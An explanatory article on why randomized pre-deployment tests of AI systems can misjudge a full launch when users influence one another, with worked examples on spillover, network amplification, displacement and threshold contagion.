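# Pre-deployment testing of AI systems when users influence each other

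## What a user test measures and what it assumes

AI developers run pre-deployment tests to find out how a new model or feature behaves before most people can use it. Some tests need no users, only fixed questions or deliberate attacks on the system. In others, called A/B tests, the developer gives the new version to a random sample of users, leaves everyone else with the current version, and compares the two groups.

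The comparison works well when each person's outcome depends only on what that person received. But people who use AI systems live with, work with and write to other people. If a chatbot changes how someone treats a partner, it also affects the partner, who may be in the other group or in neither. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know what would happen to the whole population after release, and whether a test on a few of its members can show this beforehand.

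### Benchmarks, red teaming and tests with users

In a pilot programme, the US standards agency NIST (2025) ran three kinds of test on the same chatbots. Model testing sends the system a fixed set of prompts, as a benchmark does. In red teaming, people attack the system; NIST told its testers, for instance, to make a television guide give away plot endings. In field testing, people use the system for an ordinary purpose, such as reading about a series without spoilers. NIST scored risk from 0 to 10, with 10 the highest. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in ordinary use. A travel planner scored 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36 on the same tests. The fixed prompts made the meal planner look riskier than the tests with people did, and the travel planner less risky, but the gaps are only indicative because the three scores rest on partly different questions.

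The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes from a wider literature that benchmark results do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that understanding the risk requires studying real deployments, including how different users interact with a system and the consequences. Red teaming involves people, but *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that it often lacks the controlled structure needed to estimate cause and effect. A field test without a comparison group has the same weakness. If 5% of testers sleep badly after a month of using a chatbot, the test cannot show how many of them would have slept badly without it.

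Random assignment provides the missing comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines such a trial as one that randomly assigns people, rather than prompts, to measure the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome. Most of these trials are small. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies, all but one of them randomized, and the median study had 110 participants. An A/B test randomly assigns users of a live product to different versions, usually with the current version as the control.

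A live test can detect changes in what people do, which no benchmark can. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, and a user who gets an excellent draft comes back with a harder request. On hard requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Over two rounds, the new model has the lower success rate, 81% against 87%, because its users bring it eight times as many hard requests. A benchmark would rank the new model at least as high on any fixed set of prompts. Li analyzes each user separately, assuming that different users' conversations are independent, but notes in a footnote that this assumption can fail when users learn from each other.

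### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

Statisticians describe what an experiment estimates in terms of potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each possible assignment of the system. In the simplest case each person has two, one with the new system and one without, and only one of them can be observed. Random assignment makes the treated and control groups alike on average, so the control group's average outcome estimates what the treated users' average would have been without the system. An A/B test reports the difference in means, which is the average outcome of the treated users minus that of the control users.

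Two potential outcomes per person are enough only if other people's treatment doesn't affect that person's outcome. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) uses the term interference for when one person's outcome depends on the treatments others received. In its most literal example, fertilizer washes from one experimental plot onto the next. In a social example, a voter hears a persuasive appeal and then says something different to friends. The no-interference assumption, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), rules out both. Spillover is the part of an effect that reaches a person through other people's treatment.

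If users can affect each other, a person's outcome may depend on who else has the system. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) starts from the fact that *n* people, each with or without the system, allow 2ⁿ different assignments, and that each person could in principle have a different outcome under every one. For 20 people, that makes more than a million possible outcomes per person, of which the experiment reveals one. Any analysis therefore has to assume something about who can affect whom.

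The phrase "the effect of the system" also stops having one meaning. As *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) notes, there is no longer a single obvious average effect to estimate. Two effects matter most for a decision about release:

- The direct effect is the change in a person's outcome when only that person gets the system, averaged over people.
- The launch effect is the average outcome if everyone has the system minus the average outcome if no one has it. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lists two other names for it, the global average treatment effect and the total treatment effect.

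When there is no interference the two are equal, and the difference in means estimates both.

Vaccines are a familiar exception to the no-interference assumption, which usually fails for infectious diseases, according to *Designs for Vaccine Studies*. A vaccinated person is less likely to fall ill and may also pass on less infection, so unvaccinated people in the same town benefit too. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated neighbours misses the protection that both groups receive. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* explains that measuring this protection requires comparing the town's unvaccinated people with unvaccinated people in a town where nobody had the vaccine.

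A cash-payment experiment in Kenya, which Aronow and colleagues take from Haushofer and Shapiro, shows how much an estimated effect can depend on the comparison group. The researchers chose villages at random and gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, recipients consumed $235 a month, their neighbours without a payment $188, and households in villages without any payments $217. Recipients therefore consumed $47 more than their neighbours, the comparison an ordinary A/B test would make, but only $18 more than households in villages without payments. The average across all households in the villages with payments was $211, slightly below the average in villages without them. Aronow and colleagues add that even this experiment may not show what paying every household would do, because only half the households received money in each village with payments.

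Trials of AI are also prone to contamination, which is easy to confuse with spillover and occurs when control participants use the tested AI, or a similar one, themselves. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected this to be much more common than in drug trials, where control patients can rarely get the drug. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an office where spillover occurs if an employee shares templates made with the AI tool and colleagues in the control group do better work as a result, while contamination occurs if those colleagues start using the tool. The two can overlap, since the colleagues may have heard of the tool from the employee who has it. They still need different remedies, because a company can block or monitor the control group's access, but the templates will circulate even if every control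 participant follows the rules.

### A worked example with pairs of friends

Suppose a chatbot's users come in pairs of friends who affect each other and nobody else. Without the chatbot, 10% of them suffer some harm in a year. A person's own use of the chatbot adds 2 percentage points to that risk, and the friend's use adds 1 point. Each person then has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of their own use and their friend's.

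| | Friend does not use it | Friend uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person does not use it** | 10% | 11% |
| **Person uses it** | 12% | 13% |

The direct effect is 12 − 10 = 2 points. A full launch moves everyone from the top left cell to the bottom right, so the launch effect is 13 − 10 = 3 points. In a population of a million users, a full launch harms 30,000 more people each year.

Suppose the developer runs an individually randomized test, giving the chatbot to half of the users by a separate coin toss for each. Half of the treated users have a friend who also got it, so their average risk is 12.5%. Half of the control users have such a friend too, and their average risk is 10.5%. The difference in means is 2 points. If the developer treats only 1% of users, the averages are 12.01% and 10.01%, and the difference is again 2 points. Whatever share of users is treated, the friend's contribution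 raises both averages equally and cancels out of the difference. A developer who took the 2 points as a forecast would expect 20,000 additional cases and get 30,000. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it would only estimate the same 2 points more precisely.

The developer would not get much warning from the total amount of harm either. With 1% of users treated, the rate of harm in the whole population rises from 10% to 10.03%, and the developer has no unaffected population to compare it with.

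Tossing one coin per pair solves the problem in this example. Treated users then always have a treated friend, as they would after a launch, and their risk is 13%. Control users always have an untreated friend, as they did before, and their risk is 10%. The difference in means is 3 percentage points, which is the launch effect.

An experimenter can also measure the friend's 1 point separately. Nickerson did something like this in a study of voting that Aronow and colleagues describe. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever opened the door either to vote or, as a placebo, to recycle. The study then compared turnout between the two groups of housemates who had not come to the door, since any effect on them had to come through the person who did.

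With slightly different numbers, the test could miss the harm entirely or overstate it. If a person's own use did nothing and only the friend's use added 1 point, the individually randomized test would find no effect, yet the launch would harm 10,000 more people per million. This case should worry a developer most, because the system would look safe. If a person's own use still added 2 points but the friend's use lowered the risk by 1 point, the test would again find an increase of 2 points, while the launch would raise the risk by only 1.

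The two contributions in the example add up, but this may not always be the case. Karwa and colleagues split each potential outcome into a part that depends on the person's own treatment, a part that depends on the treatment of others, and an interaction between them. Suppose that two friends who both use the chatbot encourage each other, and that this adds another point, so the bottom right cell becomes 14%. The launch effect is now 4 points, but the individually randomized test gives 2.01 points when 1% of users have the chatbot and 2.5 when half of them do. Karwa and colleagues explain that the difference in means estimates the effect of a person's own treatment, averaged over the mix of treated and untreated contacts the experiment created. It matches the direct effect only when the interaction averages out to zero. In a real network, influence can travel from one friend to the next,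 so the test can underestimate the launch effect by much more than it does in a pair.

Contamination also distorts the original example. If a fifth of the control users get the chatbot anyway, the individually randomized test gives 1.6 points instead of 2, and assigning whole pairs gives 2.4 instead of 3. Grouping people deals with the influence of friends, but not with control users who have the treatment themselves.

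### How an AI system could affect people who do not use it

The example doesn't explain the friend's 1 point. There are at least four ways an AI system could affect someone who never uses it. The system could change how a user treats that person, for instance when someone talks over a quarrel with a chatbot and comes back to their partner more forgiving or more hostile. A user could share content the system produced, such as a false claim in a family group chat. The person could imitate something the user picked up from the system, such as a diet or a way of handling money. Widespread use could also change norms or institutions, as when a school stops setting essays as homework because it assumes pupils will have AI write them.

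The choice of test depends on how users influence each other. A developer who knows which users are close can pair friends, which would capture the effects of the quarrel, the false claim and the diet as long as they stay within the pair. The school's decision applies to every pupil, in treated and control pairs alike, so its effect cancels out of either comparison. The school may not even make that decision during a small test, since it has little reason to rewrite its homework policy for one pupil in a hundred.

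## Theory: why individually randomized tests miss effects that spread

In a larger network, the share of the launch effect that an individually randomized test misses depends on how far influence travels beyond the first friend. A little of that influence can return to the person who started it.

### The bias in a linear model

Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, derived the bias for the case in which separate influences add up. Let Bᵢⱼ be the amount that treating person j adds to person i's outcome, so that Bᵢᵢ is the effect of person i's own treatment. If aᵢ is person i's outcome when nobody has the system, and zⱼ is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else, the expected outcome is

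Yᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ zⱼ

After a full launch every zⱼ is 1, and person i gains the sum of all the Bᵢⱼ. The average over N people is

launch effect = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ

In an individually randomized test, treated users are no more likely than control users to have treated friends, so other people's contributions again cancel out:

difference in means = (1/N) Σᵢ Bᵢᵢ

The launch effect adds up all N² influences, but the test recovers only the direct effect, which consists of the N influences that people have on themselves. If no influence is negative, the test's estimate cannot exceed the launch effect. Assigning friends to the same condition recovers some of the missing influences, as it did with pairs.

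The formula leaves open how large the missing terms are in a social network. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, calculated them for simulated networks, the largest with a billion users. Users in this model post more when they see their friends post more. In each period a user writes

c = λ + Δλ·z + ν·s

posts, where λ is what they would write unprompted, Δλ is what the treatment adds (z is 1 for treated users and 0 for others), and s is the number of posts their friends wrote in the previous period. The strength of influence per tie, ν, is the number of extra posts that each post seen prompts. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, arrive at the same kind of equation from individual choices. They assume that an activity costs a person more the more they do of it, and that it is worth more to them when their contacts do it too.

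Suppose a developer adds an AI feature that helps people write posts. Everyone has 20 friends and would write 100 posts a month unprompted. Having the feature adds 5, and users write one extra post for every 40 they see, so ν is 0.025. If one person gets the feature, their 20 friends each see 5 more posts and write an eighth of a post more, which is 2.5 posts in total. The friends' friends respond with another 1.25. Each round is half as large as the one before, so the total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 posts.

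Each round is νρ times the size of the one before, a ratio called the amplification. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network, which measures how strongly its ties pass influence on. When everyone has the same number of friends, ρ equals that number, so in this example νρ is 0.025 × 20 = 0.5. If νρ is below 1, the rounds add up to Δλ/(1 − νρ). If νρ is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, and posting in the model grows without limit.

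After a full launch, every user sets off 10 extra posts, so the average user writes 10 more. The launch effect is 10% of the 100 posts that people write unprompted, but the test measures 5%. If users wrote one extra post for roughly every 22 they saw, νρ would be 0.9 and the launch effect 50%, but the test would still measure 5%. In general, when people have similar numbers of friends, the test measures about 1 − νρ times the launch effect, which is half of it at νρ = 0.5 and a tenth at νρ = 0.9. Trencséni's simulations of such networks, with 100,000 users each, closely match this rule. The rule is approximate because the direct effect also includes the small influence that returns to the treated user.

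The missing part is the average indirect effect, which *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* defines as the total effect of one person's treatment on everyone else, averaged over the people treated. This effect is about 5 posts in the first case and 45 in the second.

The percentages above are relative to the 100 unprompted posts. Influence between friends also raises ordinary posting, to 200 posts a month at νρ = 0.5 and 1,000 at νρ = 0.9. The 5 posts in the test's result are therefore only 2.5% and 0.5% of total posting, while the launch effect is 5% in both cases. The test's result is too small, and it is also harder to detect because the differences between users grow with total posting while the measured effect stays at 5 posts.

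*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Facebook experiment on voting which suggests that indirect effects can be this large outside a simulation. Some users could tell others that they had voted and see how many people had done the same. Compared with a control group, this produced 60,000 additional votes among those users and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the users' own votes would have captured 18% of the total increase.

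### Treating more users or testing for longer

Giving the system to more people does not close the gap. In the posting example, a control user gains the indirect effect multiplied by the treated share, because that share is the chance that any given person around them has the feature. A treated user gains the same amount plus 5 posts from their own treatment, so the difference between the two groups is 5 posts at any treated share.

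| Treated share | Control users' gain, νρ = 0.5 | Treated users' gain, νρ = 0.5 | Control users' gain, νρ = 0.9 | Treated users' gain, νρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 40.5 | 45.5 |

The difference between the groups is 5 posts in every row, but the reason it falls short of 10 changes. When νρ is 0.5 and 10% of users have the feature, treated users gain 5.5 posts instead of 10, mainly because nine in ten of their friends don't have it yet. At 90%, treated users gain almost the full 10, but control users gain 4.5, which the test subtracts.

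Running the test for longer doesn't help either. The direct effect appears in the first period, and later rounds of influence reach both groups alike, so the difference in means settles almost at once while the launch effect keeps growing. By Trencséni's formula, the launch effect reaches 95% of its final size after 5 periods at νρ = 0.5 and after 29 at νρ = 0.9. If influence takes a day to pass from one friend to the next, a full launch at νρ = 0.9 would have added 26 of its eventual 50 posts after a week. A developer watching the test that week would have seen a steady difference of 5 posts and could easily conclude that the effect had stopped growing.

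More users or more days only narrow the 95% confidence interval around 5 posts, so it becomes less likely to contain the launch effect.

### Highly connected users

Many social networks have hubs, a few people with far more friends than everyone else. Hubs raise ρ well above the average number of friends. One user with 10,000 friends makes ρ at least 100, the square root of 10,000, even if the average user has 20. Trencséni found that ρ was 2.6 and 3.15 times the average number of friends in two kinds of simulated network with hubs, and at most 1.05 times in simulated networks without them.

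The same behaviour towards friends can then have a much larger total effect. Suppose that ν times the average number of friends is 0.3. Without hubs, νρ is also about 0.3, so a feature with a direct effect of 5 posts has a launch effect of about 7, and the test measures 70% of it. In the network where ρ is 2.6 times the average, νρ is 0.78. The 1 − νρ rule would underestimate the share that the test measures in this network, because a typical user has far fewer ties than a hub and is influenced less. Trencséni's approximation for networks with hubs gives a launch effect of about 12 posts, of which the test measures 42%.

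ρ can also depend on the size of the network. If people have similar numbers of friends, ρ stays the same as more users join. In one type of network with hubs, the largest hubs grow with the network and ρ rises with the fourth root of the number of users, so a network 10,000 times larger has a ρ ten times larger. Influence that dies out in a small community could then keep growing in the full user base, even if people respond to their friends in the same way. Amplification measured in a small pilot community may therefore change after release.

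### What the model assumes

The prediction of unlimited growth depends on the assumption that every extra post seen has the same effect. Trencséni also simulated a concave response, in which each additional post adds less than the one before. Posting then settles at a finite level however strong the influence is, and the users who see the most posts respond least to another one. The test still misses part of the launch effect. The fraction it captures is about one minus the local amplification, which measures how strongly the network multiplies a small change at its current level of activity and is always below 1. The share of users treated again makes no visible difference. Trencséni calculated the local amplification from a known response curve, but a developer would have to estimate it from data.

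Neither version covers behaviour that people adopt only once enough of their contacts have, which can spread suddenly past a tipping point. Both also assume that a treatment affects other people only by changing the treated user's own behaviour. Under that assumption, if the feature didn't make its users post more, nobody else would post more either, so a direct effect of exactly zero would mean a launch effect of zero. But a real test can only show that the direct effect is too small to detect, and at νρ = 0.9 the launch effect would be ten times the undetected direct effect.

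For many harms from AI, even a result of exactly zero would not be reassuring, as in the earlier case where only a friend's use did harm. A user might pass on a chatbot's false medical claim without acting on it, and a relative who reads it might then stop taking a medicine. In the more general model of Eckles and colleagues, Bᵢᵢ is zero in this case, but some of the other influences are not.

The calculations so far also treat the network as fixed. Trencséni simulated a feature that leads users to add friends, which makes the network denser and amplifies all posting, including what people would have written anyway. Some of the new friends are control users, so much of this effect reaches both groups and cancels out when they are compared. The more friends people add, the smaller the share of the launch effect that the test measures.

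These were all random networks built to resemble social ones. The cancellation doesn't depend on the type of network as long as influences are additive, but the size of the gap does. Trencséni therefore advises experimenters to run the simulations on their own network before choosing a design.

### Benefits gained at other people's expense

The test can also overstate an effect, as it did when a friend's use lowered the risk. Such negative influences are common when people compete for something scarce.

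Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance of being hired. An AI system improves applications so that an applicant who uses it is twice as likely to be hired as one who doesn't. If a test randomly gives half of the applicants the system, 13.3% of those with it are hired and 6.7% of those without it, an estimated benefit of 6.7 percentage points. After a full launch, everyone's application is equally good again and there are still 100 jobs, so each applicant's chance is back to 10% and the launch has no effect on employment.

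The treated applicants gained 3.3 points and the control applicants lost 3.3. The reported benefit is the difference between the two groups, so half of it is the control group's loss. Treating fewer people makes the result more misleading. If only 1% of applicants have the system, those applicants' chance is 19.8%, against 9.9% for the others, and the reported benefit rises to 9.9 points.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, studied job-placement help for young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets in France. After eight months, jobseekers assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. The gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers outside the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little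 net benefit. They could detect the displacement because they had varied the share of jobseekers assigned to the programme across labour markets, including some where nobody got help.

In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) ran a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. The treated group got help with the writing in their résumés from software that did not use generative AI. They were hired 8% more often and at 10% higher wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. The 8% difference between the two groups doesn't show whether giving everyone the software would raise total hiring. It would if better résumés led employers to fill posts they would otherwise have left empty, but if the number of posts was fixed, the software would mostly change who got them.

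Competition and contagion can therefore distort a developer's comparison of benefits and harms before a release. The test may overstate a benefit that users gain at other people's expense and understate a harm that they pass on.

### The dispute over social media and teenage mental health

Researchers who study social media already disagree about whether small effects in individual trials can rule out large effects on a whole population. The mental health of US teenagers has worsened since about 2012, and some researchers blame the mass adoption of smartphones and social media. Critics reply that people's mental health improves only slightly when experimenters ask them to stop using social media, so something else must explain most of the decline.

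In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that most randomized trials of social media measure the wrong effect for studying its harms. They usually ask people who have used social media for years to quit for one to three weeks, whereas the hypothesis concerns teenagers who join and stay for years. The trials also study a local intervention, in which one person quits and their friends keep using social media. Mass adoption is a global intervention that changes the friends' behaviour as well. Felton compares the local intervention to one person giving up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers, which reduces that person's risk of lung cancer by less than if everyone gave up.

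Other people's social media use could still affect a teenager who quits. Her friends may show her posts, or pass on anxiety and low mood that their own use has caused. If they mostly socialize online, quitting alone may leave her isolated, so a trial could find little benefit from quitting even if everyone would be better off quitting together. Institutions may also have adapted to social media. News outlets, for example, may publish more negative stories because those get shared more. Some adaptations could help, such as apps that limit screen time.

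The trial can give the same result whether social media has done great damage or little. In one hypothetical case, mass adoption has raised teenagers' average score on a distress scale by 10 points, 1 from their own use and 9 from everyone else's. In another, it has raised the average by only 1 point, all from their own use. In both cases, a teenager who quits alone improves by 1 point, assuming that the effect of her own use is quickly reversible.

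Small effects in trials are therefore compatible with large effects of mass adoption, but anyone who claims that mass adoption does more harm than the trials found needs separate evidence that the harm spreads. Felton defends the hypothesis against this one criticism without endorsing it. He notes that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too, and takes no position on whether the measured effects are small. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a similar argument about political polarization, and add that people's reactions to each other can dampen or reverse an individual effect.

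Some of that evidence could come from cluster randomization, which assigns whole schools or communities together. Felton cites one recent trial of this kind, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, as suggestive evidence that large-scale interventions have larger effects per person. However, only about a third of the people around the main participants deactivated their accounts, which makes the result harder to interpret. Felton thinks cluster trials "may also prove to be invaluable tools" for studying widespread access to generative AI, but Felton's paper contains no results on AI.

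A pre-deployment test of a new AI system avoids one problem with the social media trials, because its participants are starting to use the system rather than giving it up. It can still be too short and too local, and recruiting testers who don't know each other won't solve this. Felton points out that even if a trial's participants don't affect each other, their friends outside the trial may still affect them. One of the social media trials recruited 80 Instagram users through advertisements. Few of them are likely to have known each other, but they all still lived among people who used Instagram. When people test an unreleased chatbot, almost nobody around them has it, so the test can't show what would happen to them if everyone did.

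### What an individual trial still estimates

An individually randomized test still has some value when there is interference. In *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) worked out what such a test measures when the experimenter doesn't know who affects whom, which they call the expected average treatment effect. This is the change in a person's outcome from switching only that person's treatment while everyone else's stays fixed, averaged over all the people in the experiment. Because the result may depend on which of the others are treated, it is also averaged over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced.

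Without interference, this quantity is the ordinary average treatment effect. When influences add up, as in the linear model, it equals the direct effect whatever share of users is treated. When influences interact, it depends on the experiment's design, as in the example of the friends who encouraged each other.

Sävje and colleagues proved that the usual difference in means approaches this quantity as the sample grows, as long as interference is limited. Two people count as connected if someone's treatment affects them both. The average person may have many such connections, but the fraction of the sample they are connected to must shrink toward zero as the sample grows. The condition fails if a single person affects everybody, so very large hubs can undermine even this more modest estimate. Strictly speaking, it also fails in Trencséni's model, where everyone in a connected network affects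 everyone else at least slightly. The difference in means still works there because influence fades with distance, and Sävje and colleagues allow that weak enough interference may be harmless.

The published margin of error may be too small. Standard formulas assume that people's outcomes are independent, but they aren't if the same treated friend affects several people. Sävje and colleagues propose one correction that multiplies the estimated variance by the average number of connections per person, counting the person themselves. With an average of 100, the margin of error becomes ten times wider. Even this correction can be too small if the people with the most connections also have the most extreme outcomes.

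It also matters that people are assigned by separate coin tosses. Experimenters sometimes match participants in pairs and treat one person in each, which can improve precision when the two are similar strangers but causes a new bias when they are friends. Among the pairs of friends in the chatbot example, every treated person would have an untreated friend and a risk of 12%, while every control person would have a treated friend and a risk of 11%. The difference would be 1 point, which is smaller than both the direct effect of 2 points and the launch effect of 3 points.

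More sophisticated analysis of the same data cannot solve this problem in general. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof by Basse and Airoldi that, under similarly weak assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, even if the experimenter knows who affects whom. Estimating the launch effect requires either stronger assumptions about how influence works or a different experiment.

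The direct effect is the right quantity when a decision concerns one person and leaves everyone else's situation unchanged. Felton's examples are someone deciding whether to quit social media and a parent deciding whether to let a child join. The direct effect also suits a person wondering whether a chatbot will help them sleep, a doctor wondering whether to recommend it to a patient, or a developer who wants to know whether a new model harms its users, apart from any harm to others.

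Sävje and colleagues also consider their quantity relevant to policymakers who are deciding on marginal changes. It captures the effect on each additional user but leaves out that user's effect on everyone else. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* proves that, when independent coin tosses decide who is treated, slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment changes the average outcome in proportion to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The proof doesn't require influences to be linear. In the posting example with νρ = 0.5, treating 11% of users instead of 10% adds an average of 0.1 posts per person across the network, and only half of that increase comes from the direct effect. A developer who expands a release one percentage point at a time therefore needs to know the indirect effect at every step.

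## Theory and experiment: behaviour that spreads once enough contacts adopt it

In the linear model, each additional treated user adds about the same amount to the total, so a developer who knew the direct and indirect effects at a treated share of 1% could predict the result at 50%. Other behaviour spreads by threshold contagion, in which a person adopts a behaviour once enough of their contacts have. A pupil may start handing in AI-written homework only when enough classmates already do, and an office worker may stop checking an AI system's answers only when most colleagues have stopped. Such behaviour can stay rare for a long time and then spread through a whole population.

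### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Joining a riot, for example, becomes less risky as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter.

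In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window but nobody joins. Ninety-nine of the 100 people are the same in both crowds, and the average threshold differs by only 0.01. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are willing to do from what a group did. A pilot in which almost nobody picks up a harmful habit could therefore involve a group only slightly different from one in which the habit would spread to everyone.

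The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, the share in the next period is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to thresholds with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around an average of 25%. If their standard deviation is below about 12.2 percentage points, at most about six people in 100 riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. The average person is equally reluctant in both cases, but the second crowd has enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing.

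The outcome also depends on who happens to take part. Suppose 100 people gather at random from a large population whose thresholds are spread as evenly as the first crowd's. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that nobody among them has threshold 0, so no riot starts, and a further 14% chance that one person has threshold 0 but nobody has threshold 1, so the riot stops at one person. More than half of such groups would therefore have at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a group that matched the population exactly. A developer who recruits 100 people for a pilot draws the same kind of sample.

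### Thresholds among a person's own contacts

Most people see only what their own contacts do, so *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) defines the threshold as a fraction of a person's contacts. A single adopter can then convert only people with few contacts. At a threshold of 10%, these are people with up to ten contacts, and at a threshold of one half, people with one or two. Watts argued that one adopter can set off a cascade across a large random network only if these easily converted people form a connected cluster that includes a sizeable part of the network. In simulations with 10,000 people, cascades occurred roughly where this condition predicted.

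Watts found that cascades in densely connected networks either died out early or became very large. The large ones were rare, and their starting events could not be distinguished beforehand from those of cascades that died out. Several harmless pilots in a row would therefore be weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Whether a behaviour spreads can depend on where the first adopters are. Suppose twenty people sit in a circle, and each has four contacts, the two nearest people on either side. Everyone has a threshold of one half, so they adopt a behaviour once two of their four contacts have. If a developer treats one person and that person adopts, the person's four contacts each see only one adopter, so the behaviour doesn't spread. It doesn't spread from two treated people on opposite sides of the ring either. But if the two sit next to each other, the person on each side of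 the pair sees two adopters and joins. The next person on each side then sees two adopters as well, and after nine rounds all 20 have adopted.

The behaviour spreads to everyone if the two people sit within four places of each other, because someone between or beside them then has both as contacts. If the developer picks two people at random, there is an 8 in 19 chance (42%) that everyone adopts and an 11 in 19 chance that nobody else does.

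*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) developed the idea that some behaviours spread only to people with several contacts who have already adopted them. As *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) summarizes the argument, news or a disease can pass through a single contact, so it spreads fastest along long ties, which connect people who have no friends in common. A behaviour that is costly, difficult or contrary to existing norms usually needs encouragement from more than one person. A long tie connects a person to only one adopter, whereas in a close-knit group the same few adopters are contacts of many people and can encourage them together. On the ring, a single tie to the far side would carry a rumour across at once, but not this kind of behaviour.

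People who haven't adopted a behaviour can also make others less likely to adopt it, which Centola and Macy call contested contagion. *Data-adaptive exposure thresholds for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the Average Treatment Effect* (Thiyageswaran, McCormick and Brennan, 2024) repeats Centola and Macy's example of litter on a beach. Someone might clean up alone on a beach that ten people use, but would find it futile on a beach that 1,000 people use unless many others helped. In such cases, adoption depends on the fraction of a person's contacts who have adopted, as in Watts's model, so a person with many contacts needs more adopters among them.

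### The critical treated share

Trencséni simulated what an individually randomized test finds when a feature spreads in this way. The examples are a group chat and a multiplayer game, which are useful only when friends use them too. Every treated user adopts the feature, and a control user adopts it once a given fraction of their friends have. Everyone who has adopted behaves alike, whether or not the developer treated them. The test therefore misses exactly those control users whom the feature has reached:

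difference in means ÷ launch effect = 1 − probability that a control user has adopted

In simulated networks of 100,000 users, when the share of users treated was below a critical value, the spread stalled, few control users adopted the feature, and the test measured almost all of the launch effect. Above that value, the feature reached almost everyone, and there was almost no difference between the treated and control groups. The critical value was higher when the adoption threshold was higher.

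A formula by Gleeson and Cahalane, which Trencséni uses, predicts the critical share in networks where a person's friends are not friends of each other. Take a large random network in which everyone has four contacts and a threshold of one half, as on the ring. Let p be the treated share and u the probability that a given contact adopts without this person's influence. The contact either received the treatment or sees at least two adopters among their three other contacts, so

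u = p + (1 − p)(3u² − 2u³)

If p is below one ninth, or 11.1%, the equation has a solution with u below one quarter, and the spread stops there. Above one ninth, the only solution is u = 1, and everyone adopts. The table gives the share of the launch effect that the test would detect in this network, next to the average result in a population of many separate rings of 20.

| Treated share | Separate rings of 20 | One large random network |
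|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 86% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | 87% |
| 12% | 51% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |

Among the separate rings, the result falls gradually because the behaviour either spreads through a ring or doesn't, independently of the other rings. In the large network, it falls suddenly between 10% and 12%. Trencséni likewise found an earlier and less sudden change in networks where a user's friends are often friends with each other. In networks with communities, one community that happened to have more treated users could start the spread early.

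Trencséni advises testing such features at several treated shares. If the difference between the groups shrinks as more users receive the feature, that is a warning sign that the behaviour is reaching control users. In the linear model, the difference stayed the same at every share. The table suggests that the warning can also come late. A developer who tested at 1% and then at 5% in the large network would see the result fall by about two percent, which random variation would easily hide. At 12%, the developer would see no difference and might conclude that the feature had no effect, even though everyone in both groups had adopted the behaviour. Only a comparison with the control group's earlier behaviour would reveal this.

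### When treatment only makes adoption easier

In these examples the treatment itself makes people adopt the behaviour, so a small test measures the effect per user well. If adopting it makes each person lose an hour of sleep, a test on 1% of users will measure a loss of almost an hour. The developer would still misjudge how many people a partial release affects, since giving the feature to 12% of users in the large network changes everyone's behaviour.

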